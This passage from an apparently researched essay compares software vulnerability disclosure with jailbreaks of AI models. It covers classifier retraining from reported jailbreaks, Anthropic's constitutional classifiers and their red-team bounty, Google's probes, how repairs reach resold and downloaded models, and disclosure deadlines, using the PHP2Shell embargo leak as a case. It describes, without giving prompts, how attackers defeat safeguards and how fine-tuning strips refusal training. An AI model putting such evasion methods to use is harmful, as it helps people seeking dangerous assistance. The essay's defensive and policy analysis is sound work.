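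Confidentiality terms like those of the weapons bounties would have done far more damage in 2003 than a faulty list of recipients. If Brumley and Boneh had accepted $50,000 from OpenSSL under an NDA covering all their findings, they would have needed OpenSSL's consent to tell CERT/CC. Without it, the developers of libgcrypt and cryptlib, whose code had the same weakness, would have heard nothing from them. OpenSSL could have warned those developers itself, but it had not finished its own patch when the paper came out.

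## Repairing a class of jailbreaks across hosted, resold and downloadable models

OpenSSL's developers could stop the timing attack without recognising an attacker's numbers, because blinding randomises every input, whoever sent it. Jailbreaks have no exact counterpart to this defence, because a language model is meant to respond to what its input says.

A server can scramble the number it receives, decrypt it and unscramble the result, because decryption works on any number. A chatbot, however, is useful only if its behaviour depends on the user's request. Something therefore has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and it will sometimes be wrong.

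A safeguard classifier can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one. Developers have to measure both error rates, and the results depend on the test requests. Attackers choose their requests to get past the classifier, so one that misses 1% of this month's attacks may miss far more next month, even if nobody changes it.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model would come closer to protection by construction. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes how developers try this by filtering the training data, and why it falls short. The same biology helps people design vaccines and modify pathogens. A model can also piece together a dangerous answer from harmless material, and a user can paste in whatever the developer removed. Developers can instead withhold a capable model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. As with the removal of RSA key exchange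 from TLS 1.3, honest users lose access too.

### From one reported example to a class

Suppose a researcher reports a prompt that disguises a forbidden request. The developer could block that exact text, but an attacker would only have to reword it. A better repair is to have a language model write many prompts that apply the same disguise to other forbidden subjects, then train the classifier to block them all. Because these prompts share a disguise but cover different subjects, the classifier learns to detect the disguise. The training set also needs harmless requests, or the classifier would block too much.

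*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works. The researchers gave the defence one successful example of each of six published jailbreaking strategies. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variants per strategy, which the researchers used to retrain an existing classifier, Llama Guard 2. They tested the retrained classifier as an input filter for three models: GPT-4o and two smaller ones with downloadable weights.

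Retraining the classifier cut the success rate of new attacks that used the same strategies by an average of 99.6%. For attacks that used altered versions of the strategies, which it had not been trained on, the reduction was 93.6%. These reductions are relative, so of every 1,000 attacks of each kind that would have worked before, about four that used the same strategies and 64 that used altered ones would still work.

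Much of the classifier's effectiveness came from the generated variants. When the researchers trained it on the original examples alone, repeated many times, about 12% of attacks succeeded across both test sets. With 1,000 variants per strategy, about 1.3% did. The researchers also had a language model write text-matching rules. These worked well on familiar attacks, but their performance fell much more than the classifier's on altered ones, as one would expect of a defence tied to particular wording.

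Retraining caused few extra refusals of ordinary requests. The test may understate the increase somewhat, because the researchers drew their harmless training examples and harmless test questions from the same collection of conversations.

A more serious limitation is that Peng and colleagues prepared the altered attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep changing a blocked prompt until a version worked. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that attackers who knew the method might design prompts to evade it. They also noted that rapid repair is inadequate when a single harmful answer can do great damage, because the developer repairs the flaw only after someone has found it. Disclosure helps because a researcher's report can give the developer the first example before a criminal's attack does.

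By 2026 at least one company was routinely repairing safeguards this way. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Sangfor Technologies, a Shenzhen security company that sells a small safeguard classifier. When staff confirm a new jailbreak or a type of harm the classifier doesn't cover, they give the system a description and at least 30 examples. For a jailbreak, the system works out rules for rewriting other requests in the same disguise, then applies them to requests from ten categories of harm and to safe requests. A typical round produces about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless.

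Some harmless examples are deliberately close to the harmful ones. For instance, when the system learned to block help with gambling operations, its harmless examples included material that discourages gambling. Without such examples, a classifier could score well in training by blocking every mention of the subject.

The system also chooses training examples based on the current classifier's mistakes. Ming and colleagues found that a classifier given an unfamiliar threat tends to block almost everything or let almost everything through, so they give more weight to examples of the kind it misclassifies.

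With Sangfor's system, a repair takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over. Sangfor sells the product and set the standard for success itself, so the success rate warrants some caution. Even so, these repairs are much faster than OpenSSL's, which published its patch 34 days after CERT/CC's notice, although the remedy had been public for years.

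### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

A developer can also try to cover a whole subject before anyone reports a jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic does this for weapons. The company writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model writes requests and answers of both kinds, and other programs translate and paraphrase them and add known jailbreak styles.

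Anthropic trained two classifiers on this material. One checked the user's request, and the other scored the model's answer as it appeared and could cut it off.

The company then offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions about weapons. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot service, so the company could not have offered it to customers.

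Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version for chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks. The jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to less than 5%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. The cost of running the model rose by 23.7%. When they applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the refusal rate was about 1.74%.

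The human attackers spent thousands of hours on a system that refused far too many requests. The version with tolerable refusal rates faced only automated tests in that study, so these results don't show how well it would withstand human attackers.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes the next generation of classifiers, with human testing at every stage. It reports three main changes. A single classifier now judges the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A classifier that needs little computing screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier, so a false alarm from the first takes some computing time but does not itself cause a refusal. In the final version, the first classifier is a probe, a very small classifier that uses internal numbers the model has already computed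 while writing its answer.

The researchers counted a jailbreak as a serious vulnerability if it got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions:

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
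| Single classifier for request and answer | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the classifiers need less computing. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run the model, which is less than the estimated slowdown from blinding. The extra computing is therefore no longer a good reason for a large developer to go without such a classifier.

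The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic advertised an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but much of it probably came from different settings and measurements. When Cunningham and colleagues set up the 2025 design again for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final system also refused more than the two designs before it.

The vulnerability counts are also too small to settle how much safer the final system is. At the 2025 design's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. If the discoveries were independent, the chance of finding no more than one would have been

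$$e^{-3.7}(1+3.7) \approx 12\%$$

So a system no better than the old one could have produced this result by luck about one time in eight. The test questions and rewards also changed between rounds. The final system is probably stronger, but the data aren't enough to conclude from the rates in the table that it is nearly four times stronger.

Skilled attackers have found universal jailbreaks for the 2025 design and for the two-stage version without a probe, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of none for the final system.

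The averages also don't show that false alarms affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Chemists thus face the same problem as the programmers whose work the retrained Fable 5 classifier interrupts.

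### Google and its critics

These results bear on the disagreement between Google, which considers jailbreaks a long-term problem, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who think defenders can block a whole class of them after seeing a few examples. The two critics do not name a method, but their description fits the experiment by Peng and colleagues.

Google's researchers have produced evidence for both positions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google now uses such probes in Gemini. The best probe made about as few errors as a full language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probe for clear cases and a language model for the remaining 8% or so worked better than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

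However, the researchers had trouble whenever real use differed from the training data. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts took more than ten times the resources. They designed new probes that handled length better, but these only partly solved the problems of jailbreaks and long conversations. Cyber misuse is especially hard to detect because an attacker's request can look almost identical to one from someone defending a network.

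Kramár and colleagues also wrote that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and cited other work arguing that doing so may be impossible. When Google calls the problem long-term, it has in mind attackers who can try repeatedly and need to succeed only once.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. This was apparently the FAR.AI test that broke Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. Blocking one class does not help much if hundreds of others work. But the other two models withstood the test, so developers can evidently block most combinations of known techniques. Somebody has reported finding a universal jailbreak for one of those two, GPT-5.6 Sol, either before or after the test, which suggests that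 new techniques still work.

The evidence supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave on what a company can do with a report. A developer with a retraining system can block most prompts that use the reported technique, along with many variations, in about a day. No evidence yet supports the stronger claim that the whole class then stays blocked against a determined attacker. Google is right about that, but it is a poor reason to leave reports unread, because this kind of repair needs a steady supply of new examples.

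Google may already be collecting some of those examples. According to SecurityWeek, reports that users send from inside its AI products should include the model, the context and other technical details. A retraining system can start from the conversation, even without the finder's explanation. Someone at Google would still have to separate the dangerous conversations from complaints about rude or mistaken answers.

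### How far a repair travels

A developer that repairs a model on its own service can protect every user at once, though it still has to test the new classifier for false alarms, which may take days.

Repairs can take an extra step when a cloud company resells the model. The developer can directly update safeguards that it operates itself, but if the cloud company runs them on its own machines, the cloud company has to install the update. The cloud company is more likely to run the safeguards if they include a probe, because a probe reads numbers the model computes internally and so has to run alongside the model. Even the closely watched repair of Fable 5 did not reach every seller at the same time.

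A company that builds a product on a hosted model usually can't retrain the model, but it can screen requests with its own classifier. The Frontier Model Forum notes that classifiers and user monitoring may be useful to such companies too. For example, a retailer whose assistant only needs to discuss shoes could block all requests about chemistry, which is a much simpler rule than any the model's developer could impose on everyone.

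Many businesses choose a fixed, dated version of a model so that their software's behaviour won't change without warning. The developer can't improve that version's refusal training without breaking its promise to leave the version unchanged. It can release a better model, but it then has to wait for customers to switch or for the old version's retirement date.

A separate classifier avoids most of this wait, because the developer can replace it without changing the old model. Customers may still notice, since requests that used to work might fail. A probe is less portable. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on that model's internal activations, so a developer that still offers five versions would probably need five probes. Supporting old versions therefore makes security harder to maintain, which customers who rely on those versions may not see.

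Retiring a hosted model at least ends the problem for that model. Once the developer switches off an old version, nobody can send it a request, whereas the makers of SSL 2.0 had no way to switch off the protocol.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on one's own examples, creates a copy that differs from the original. If the copy stays on the developer's machines, the developer can keep its classifiers in front of it, although a probe may become less accurate as the model's internal numbers change. If someone fine-tunes a downloaded model, the original developer may not know the copy exists.

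If the developer later publishes a safer version of the downloadable model, fine-tuned copies of the old version stay as they are. Their owners would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version and test the result. Programs with OpenSSL built into them posed a similar problem in 2003, but rebuilding a program is usually quicker and more predictable than retraining a model.

The developer of a downloadable model can offer a repair but cannot apply it. An honest operator, such as a hospital or bank that runs its own model, could install an improved classifier within hours of its release. Two of the three models that Peng and colleagues protected were downloadable, and so was the classifier they retrained. Ming and colleagues used a classifier with 1.7 billion parameters, which is small enough that running it beside a much larger model adds little computation.

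Many operators of downloaded models would probably apply a fix late or never, as server administrators did. The developer has no list of operators to notify, because anyone can copy the weights and pass them on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to share jailbreak data for training classifiers through a trusted body that would store it securely. Smaller operators could benefit if that body also released the trained classifiers. The training data would have to stay private because it would contain working attacks.

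Developers may not be able to avoid these problems by removing dangerous knowledge from a model before they publish its weights. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may be able to restore "unlearned" abilities with modest effort by fine-tuning on a small set of examples. Filtering the training data may last longer, but it has the drawbacks described earlier, and developers cannot apply it to models they have already released.

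### When the owner does not want the repair

The comparison with unpatched servers works for the hospital and the bank, because they want their systems to behave safely and their own patients and customers may suffer if they delay. Even a careless server administrator usually benefits from the patch.

Someone who downloads a model to misuse it will not install a better classifier, and can remove the one that came with it. Reminders, automatic updates and clearer advisories all helped with servers because their owners might want to fix the flaw, but they do not help when the user gains nothing from a safeguard. Such a person may not even need a jailbreak, since fine-tuning can undo the model's training to refuse.

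The share of systems repaired also matters less than it did for servers, because someone looking for dangerous help needs only one model that still provides it. Let $c_i$ stand for how much harmful help model $i$ can give, and let $U$ be the set of models whose safeguards that person can defeat or remove. The help available is then

$$H = \max_{i \in U} c_i$$

Suppose two hosted models can be jailbroken and score 9 and 7 for the help they would then give, while the most capable downloadable model scores 6. Repairing the first reduces the most help available from 9 to 7. Repairing both reduces it to 6, and further repairs to hosted models can't lower it. If someone later publishes the weights of a model that scores 8, both earlier repairs lose most of their value, even though the classifiers still work as well as before.

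This simple formula understates how useful repairs are. Not all attackers know which model is weakest, and running a large model privately takes more money and skill than using a chatbot. A repair to a popular service may therefore stop many impulsive or unskilled people even when a determined group has an alternative. The formula is most accurate for the best-equipped attackers, who could also do the most harm.

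Counting the privately run models that an internet scan can find would measure this danger poorly, because a scan misses anyone who runs a model on a disconnected computer. One such person may matter more than thousands of badly configured machines. The scan finds owners who have left a model open to strangers, perhaps by mistake. Many of them would probably welcome a warning, just as the operators of servers with Heartbleed acted sooner when researchers wrote to them.

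When nobody can repair the model, the remaining protection has to come from defending the attacker's targets. The Frontier Model Forum lists ways developers can help, such as sharing information with governments and supporting defensive research. For cyberattacks, this means finding and fixing flaws in the targeted software before someone with an unguarded model finds them. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing were using Mythos 5 to do this. Installing those fixes again falls to ordinary server administrators.

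## How long to wait before publishing

A developer can repair a hosted AI model in a day or two, while many server operators take months to install a patch. Nobody can recall a model once strangers have downloaded it. The best time to publish a flaw differs in each case. Even so, people who report software flaws have mostly used fixed deadlines, because a vendor can't easily argue with a rule that applies to everyone.

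### Deadlines after 2003

In 2003 the best-known disclosure deadline was CERT/CC's 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, later chose a longer one. According to Google Project Zero (2019), for more than a decade before that, Google's researchers had let vendors set the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came.

The team now gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team waits another 30 days so that people can install the patch, then publishes the details. If there is no patch, the team publishes on day 90, although a vendor that commits to releasing one within the next two weeks can get an extension. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days.

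By July 2025 Google Project Zero had published 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch, or 4.5%. After the team began offering extensions in 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 flaws within 90 days and 238 in the following two weeks, and missed both dates for 60. The number of late patches that arrived within the extension suggests that vendors plan their work around the deadline. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of those that had no deadline, so some of that speed came from making other reports wait.

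In July 2025 the team also began publishing a notice within about a week of each report. Willis (2025) announced the trial and said each notice would name the vendor, the product and the dates, but give no technical details. The notices were meant for companies that build on another vendor's code and often ship a fix long after that vendor has written it. GnuTLS's developers, who depended on libgcrypt, were in that position in 2003. Willis conceded that a notice might bring only unwelcome attention to a vendor on whom no other company depends. An AI company that serves a model only from its own machines is close to that kind of vendor.

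In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Schneier welcomed the extra pressure on vendors but warned that a notice that doesn't indicate severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google is not neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero listed flaws it had reported to Apple on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January.

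The guide that CISA and its four partner agencies published in July 2026 does not recommend a number of days. A vendor may choose a fixed period, a minimum, a maximum or a starting point for negotiation. The agencies want vendors to release a remedy within the period they have promised, even if that means releasing it outside their usual schedule. They also oppose "silent fixes", repairs that a vendor makes without mentioning the flaw, because customers are less likely to install them. That reason doesn't apply to a hosted chatbot, because its users don't have to install fixes.

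Anthropic, whose models find flaws in other people's software, plans much shorter deadlines. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. The company aims to publish critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days, instead of the previous 90, and all others after 45, or as soon as a patch is available. A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days. Anthropic normally withholds full technical details until 30 days after the patch. These periods are close to those that Christey and Wysopal proposed in 2002.

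The new deadlines apply only to the makers of software in which Anthropic finds flaws. They don't limit how long Anthropic may take when an outsider reports a jailbreak of Claude.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, sets deadlines for reporting exploited flaws to the authorities. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a remedy. These duties apply from 11 September 2026. The Act also requires suppliers in the EU to have a disclosure policy, as CISA and its partners note, but it does not specify when an outside finder should publish.

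It is unclear how far these duties extend to jailbreaks. The Act counts a flaw as actively exploited when somebody has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Someone who jailbreaks a model downloaded to their own computer owns the system, so the developer would probably have nothing to report.

### Why deadlines are getting shorter

An embargo helps only if attackers don't find the flaw in the meantime, and AI makes that harder to count on. Stanley (2026) raised this problem in April in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, on oss-security, a mailing list about open source security. Stanley's projects were receiving a seemingly endless stream of reports from people who used language models to look for flaws. Stanley reasoned that if one person could find a flaw that way, others probably could easily find it too, and was tempted to stop using embargoes for such reports.

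Stanley also worried that a researcher's conversation about a secret flaw might later help someone else find it, because AI companies train their models on what users type. This is probably the weaker concern, because the company would first have to train and release a new model, which usually takes longer than a short embargo.

The strongest argument against shorter deadlines is that maintainers need time to write patches. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about 12%. That share should rise, since some of the reports were only days old, but vendors met Project Zero's deadline for more than 95% of the flaws it reported. Anthropic promises to try to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports. If most projects missed a 30-day deadline, Anthropic would have to publish thousands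 of unpatched flaws or ignore its own policy.

### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language that roughly 70% of websites use. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

PHP's developers had seen the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, but nobody then knew how to exploit it. Every repair they considered had a drawback, such as breaking older software, and they could not agree on which drawback to accept. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure". The foundation, a non-profit that pays for some of PHP's development, blames both the way the security team made decisions and the team's lack of staff.

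On 11 August 2026, OpenAI and Calif, a security firm auditing PHP with the help of AI, each reported the same underlying problem. This supports Stanley's point about rediscovery, but it is not a clean test. Calif was working within an OpenAI programme, so both had the same reason to examine PHP that summer.

PHP's developers planned to publish the fix on 22 October, 72 days after those reports, and gave it in advance to large web hosts and to companies that distribute PHP. The two flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 Greenwich time on 20 October. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reported that the user had not known about the restrictions.

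More leaks followed, according to Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026). Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, and copies kept spreading after the firm deleted it. The foundation thought the video helped people trying to write exploits, though it saw no working exploits that evening. Early the next day, Chainguard, one of the distributors with advance access, released software containing the fix while other PHP users were still waiting for it. An attacker could then compare the old and new versions to see what had changed.

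Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of exploits had justified releasing the fix early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argued that those reports did not withstand scrutiny. Even if Lorenc was right about the danger, Chainguard protected its own customers but put everyone else at greater risk by releasing the fix alone.

PHP's developers released the patches on 21 October, a day early and about 23 hours after the first leak. They said they couldn't have released them sooner because they were still packaging them. That day, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and Japanese banks suspended services. Many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the update, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

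Attackers had started trying to exploit the flaws before the leak. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, thought someone had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. Either explanation counts against a longer embargo.

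Attempts multiplied after the release, but few of the early ones are known to have succeeded. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring servers had recorded 209,276 attempts by 28 October. Two succeeded, both from one address and against servers that GreyNoise had deliberately left vulnerable.

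Other reports described worse damage. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, wrote that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network connected to the US government. On 4 November, Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described an exploit that was severely damaging servers. Yet a month later Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the alarm had been "mass hysteria". The evidence suggests that by 30 October, when Whittaker assessed the situation, some targeted attacks had succeeded but there had been no wave of mass break-ins. The evidence for November is less clear.

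Whittaker gave the embargo much of the credit, because the largest hosts had the fix before the public knew about the flaws. But Whittaker noted that the flaws were hard to exploit, and an easier pair might have done far more damage during those 23 hours.

Some operators still patch late or never, much as in 2003. Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems may never get a patch. At least 758,000 internet addresses reported PHP versions so old that the developers no longer fix them. Operators who patched in October had to patch again a month later. According to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026), the November release fixed seven more critical flaws, including one left by an incomplete PHP2Shell repair.

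Anthropic's upcoming 30-day deadline would have expired on 10 September, or on 24 September with the extension, nearly four weeks before PHP had a patch. The policy lets Anthropic wait longer when a repair is exceptionally complex, as this one was. But it is hard for anyone who finds a flaw to tell whether a project faces a complex repair or is merely slow.

### A calculation with invented numbers

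The best publication date depends on who installs the repair, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose misuse of a flaw does 1 unit of harm a day while the flaw is secret, since a few attackers may already know of it, and 5 units a day once it is public. These numbers and the repair times below are invented.

Take three systems:

- The developer of a hosted AI model repairs it on day 10.
- A server patch is ready on day 30. Operators install it only after they have heard about the flaw, and the number of exposed servers then halves every 60 days.
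- People use a downloaded AI model for 365 days, and nobody repairs it.

For the servers, publication on day $P$ gives a total cost of

$$C(P) = P + 5\max(0,\,30-P) + \frac{5\times 60}{\ln 2}$$

The first term is the harm done during the days when the flaw is secret, and the second is the harm done on any days when it is public but has no patch. The last term, about 433, is the total misuse while operators gradually install the patch. The finder can't reduce this misuse by choosing a different publication date.

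| Published on | Hosted model | Servers | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 50 | 583 | 1,825 |
| Day 30 | 10 | 463 | 1,705 |
| Day 90 | 10 | 523 | 1,465 |

For servers, publishing on the day the patch is ready does the least harm. Each day of publishing earlier adds 4 units of harm, because attackers learn of a flaw that nobody can yet fix, while each day of delay after the patch adds 1 unit, because operators who would have patched don't know they need to.

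Waiting after the patch is even worse if attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch itself. Google Project Zero reports that attackers study patches and quickly work out what the vendor didn't disclose. Suppose they succeed on day 30, while operators hear nothing until day 90. The flaw then does 5 units of harm a day for 60 days in which nobody patches, and the total rises from 523 to 763.

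Publishing before the hosted model is repaired multiplies the harm by up to five, but the harm is the same for any publication date from day 10 onwards. Users do not have to do anything themselves, so a delay does not deprive them of any protection. The finder only has to wait for the repair. If the developer can retrain a classifier in a day, as Sangfor does, a 90-day deadline is far longer than the repair requires.

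The best publication date changes when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Suppose one developer repairs its model on day 10 and another on day 40, and misuse of each model does the same harm as before. The total harm is 170 units if the finder publishes on day 10 and 50 units if the finder publishes on day 40. The finder should wait for the slower company, within reason, and needs to be free to warn it, which some confidentiality agreements make difficult.

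For the downloaded model, each day of delay lowers the total by 4 units through the end of the year. If the finder kept the jailbreak secret all year, the total would be 365 units, less than any figure in that column. Publication can't prompt a repair of a downloaded model, so the finder has to decide how much detail to publish rather than when.

The result for the servers depends heavily on the assumption that operators patch only after the flaw is published. If most servers updated automatically on day 30, they would not depend on operators hearing about the flaw, and the result would be closer to the hosted model's. The assumption did not hold for PHP's large hosts, which had the patch before publication. An embargo that lets some operators patch early can therefore do less harm than the table suggests, provided nobody leaks the patch.

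### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats the repair date as fixed, but publication can bring it forward. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues tested this with records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. They found that once a flaw was public, the chance that its vendor would release a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times.

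If that effect were constant, publishing at once would cut an average wait of 30 days to about 12. With the invented figures, 12 public days cause 60 units of harm and 30 secret days cause 30, so immediate publication still does more harm. It would do less if publication multiplied misuse by less than 2.5 instead of by five. The effect on vendors therefore matters, but it doesn't settle the question for flaws that are easy to exploit.

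A deadline puts pressure on the vendor without exposing most flaws before they have a patch. As evidence that its deadline works, Google Project Zero cites one vendor that responded 40% faster over seven years and another that doubled how often it issued security updates. Google chose those examples, and both vendors may have had other reasons to improve. PHP's developers, who faced no deadline, put off a hard decision for about two years, then made the repair their top priority once outsiders showed that the flaw was dangerous.

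A vendor will also take a deadline less seriously if it has seen the finder let earlier ones pass without consequence, even for good reasons. VulnCheck, a security company, noted nearly three weeks after Anthropic launched its public record of reported flaws that ten findings had passed the old 90-day limit without publication. Anthropic may have had good reasons in each case.

Publication also helps defenders who cannot write the fix themselves. Operators of PHP sites could take them offline or block suspicious requests, and a school that has licensed a chatbot could restrict its use until the developer fixes it. Other developers can test their own models for the same weakness. These benefits are greatest before the flaw is fixed, when publication is also most dangerous.

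Finally, the table leaves out the value of public accountability. Its figures give a finder no reason to report publicly on a hosted model once the developer has repaired it. But without such reports, customers would not learn which companies' safeguards fail often or which companies take months to respond, and regulators would know only what the companies chose to tell them.

### Publishing a summary without the method

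A finder can provide much of that accountability without publishing the jailbreak. A summary could name the model and the kind of harm, and give the dates and test results, but leave out the prompt and the harmful answers. Suppose, in the calculation, that a summary raised misuse of the downloaded model only from 1 unit a day to 1.2. Publishing it on day 0 would result in 438 units of misuse over the year, compared with 1,825 for the full method.

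Software developers already publish such summaries. On 20 October, PHP's security team announced that it would fix two critical flaws the next day at 14:00. Redmond (2026) noted in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* that the team rated both flaws 9.2 out of 10 for severity but did not reveal what they were or which versions they affected. Administrators could arrange to be available for the release, and attackers learned little they could use.

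A summary of a jailbreak has to be vaguer than a summary of a software flaw. Google Project Zero defends publishing even demonstration code, because the code usually exposes only one of the flaws an attack needs, and an attacker who could build the rest could probably have managed without help. But a jailbreak prompt may need no further work, and even a sentence describing how it disguises a request may be enough for a skilled person to write a new one.

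Secrecy also lasts longer after a developer repairs a hosted model, because attackers can't download the new classifier and compare it with the old one the way they can with a server patch. They can still send it many prompts to see what it blocks, but that takes effort and may get their accounts suspended. Withholding the prompt therefore remains useful after the repair, especially if the same jailbreak works on models that people have downloaded.

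The drawback is that readers have to trust the summary. Anthropic partly addresses this in its record of software flaws by publishing a hash of each finding, a short code that anyone can compute from the full text but that nobody can practically turn back into it. Changing even one character gives a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the details, readers can recompute the hash and confirm that the company hasn't altered them since posting it.

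A finder could publish a hash of a jailbreak report on the day it goes to the developer, and use it later to prove what the report contained. The hash would not show that the jailbreak worked. Someone trusted by both the finder and the public would have to test that privately, particularly for a downloaded model, where the full details may never be safe to publish.
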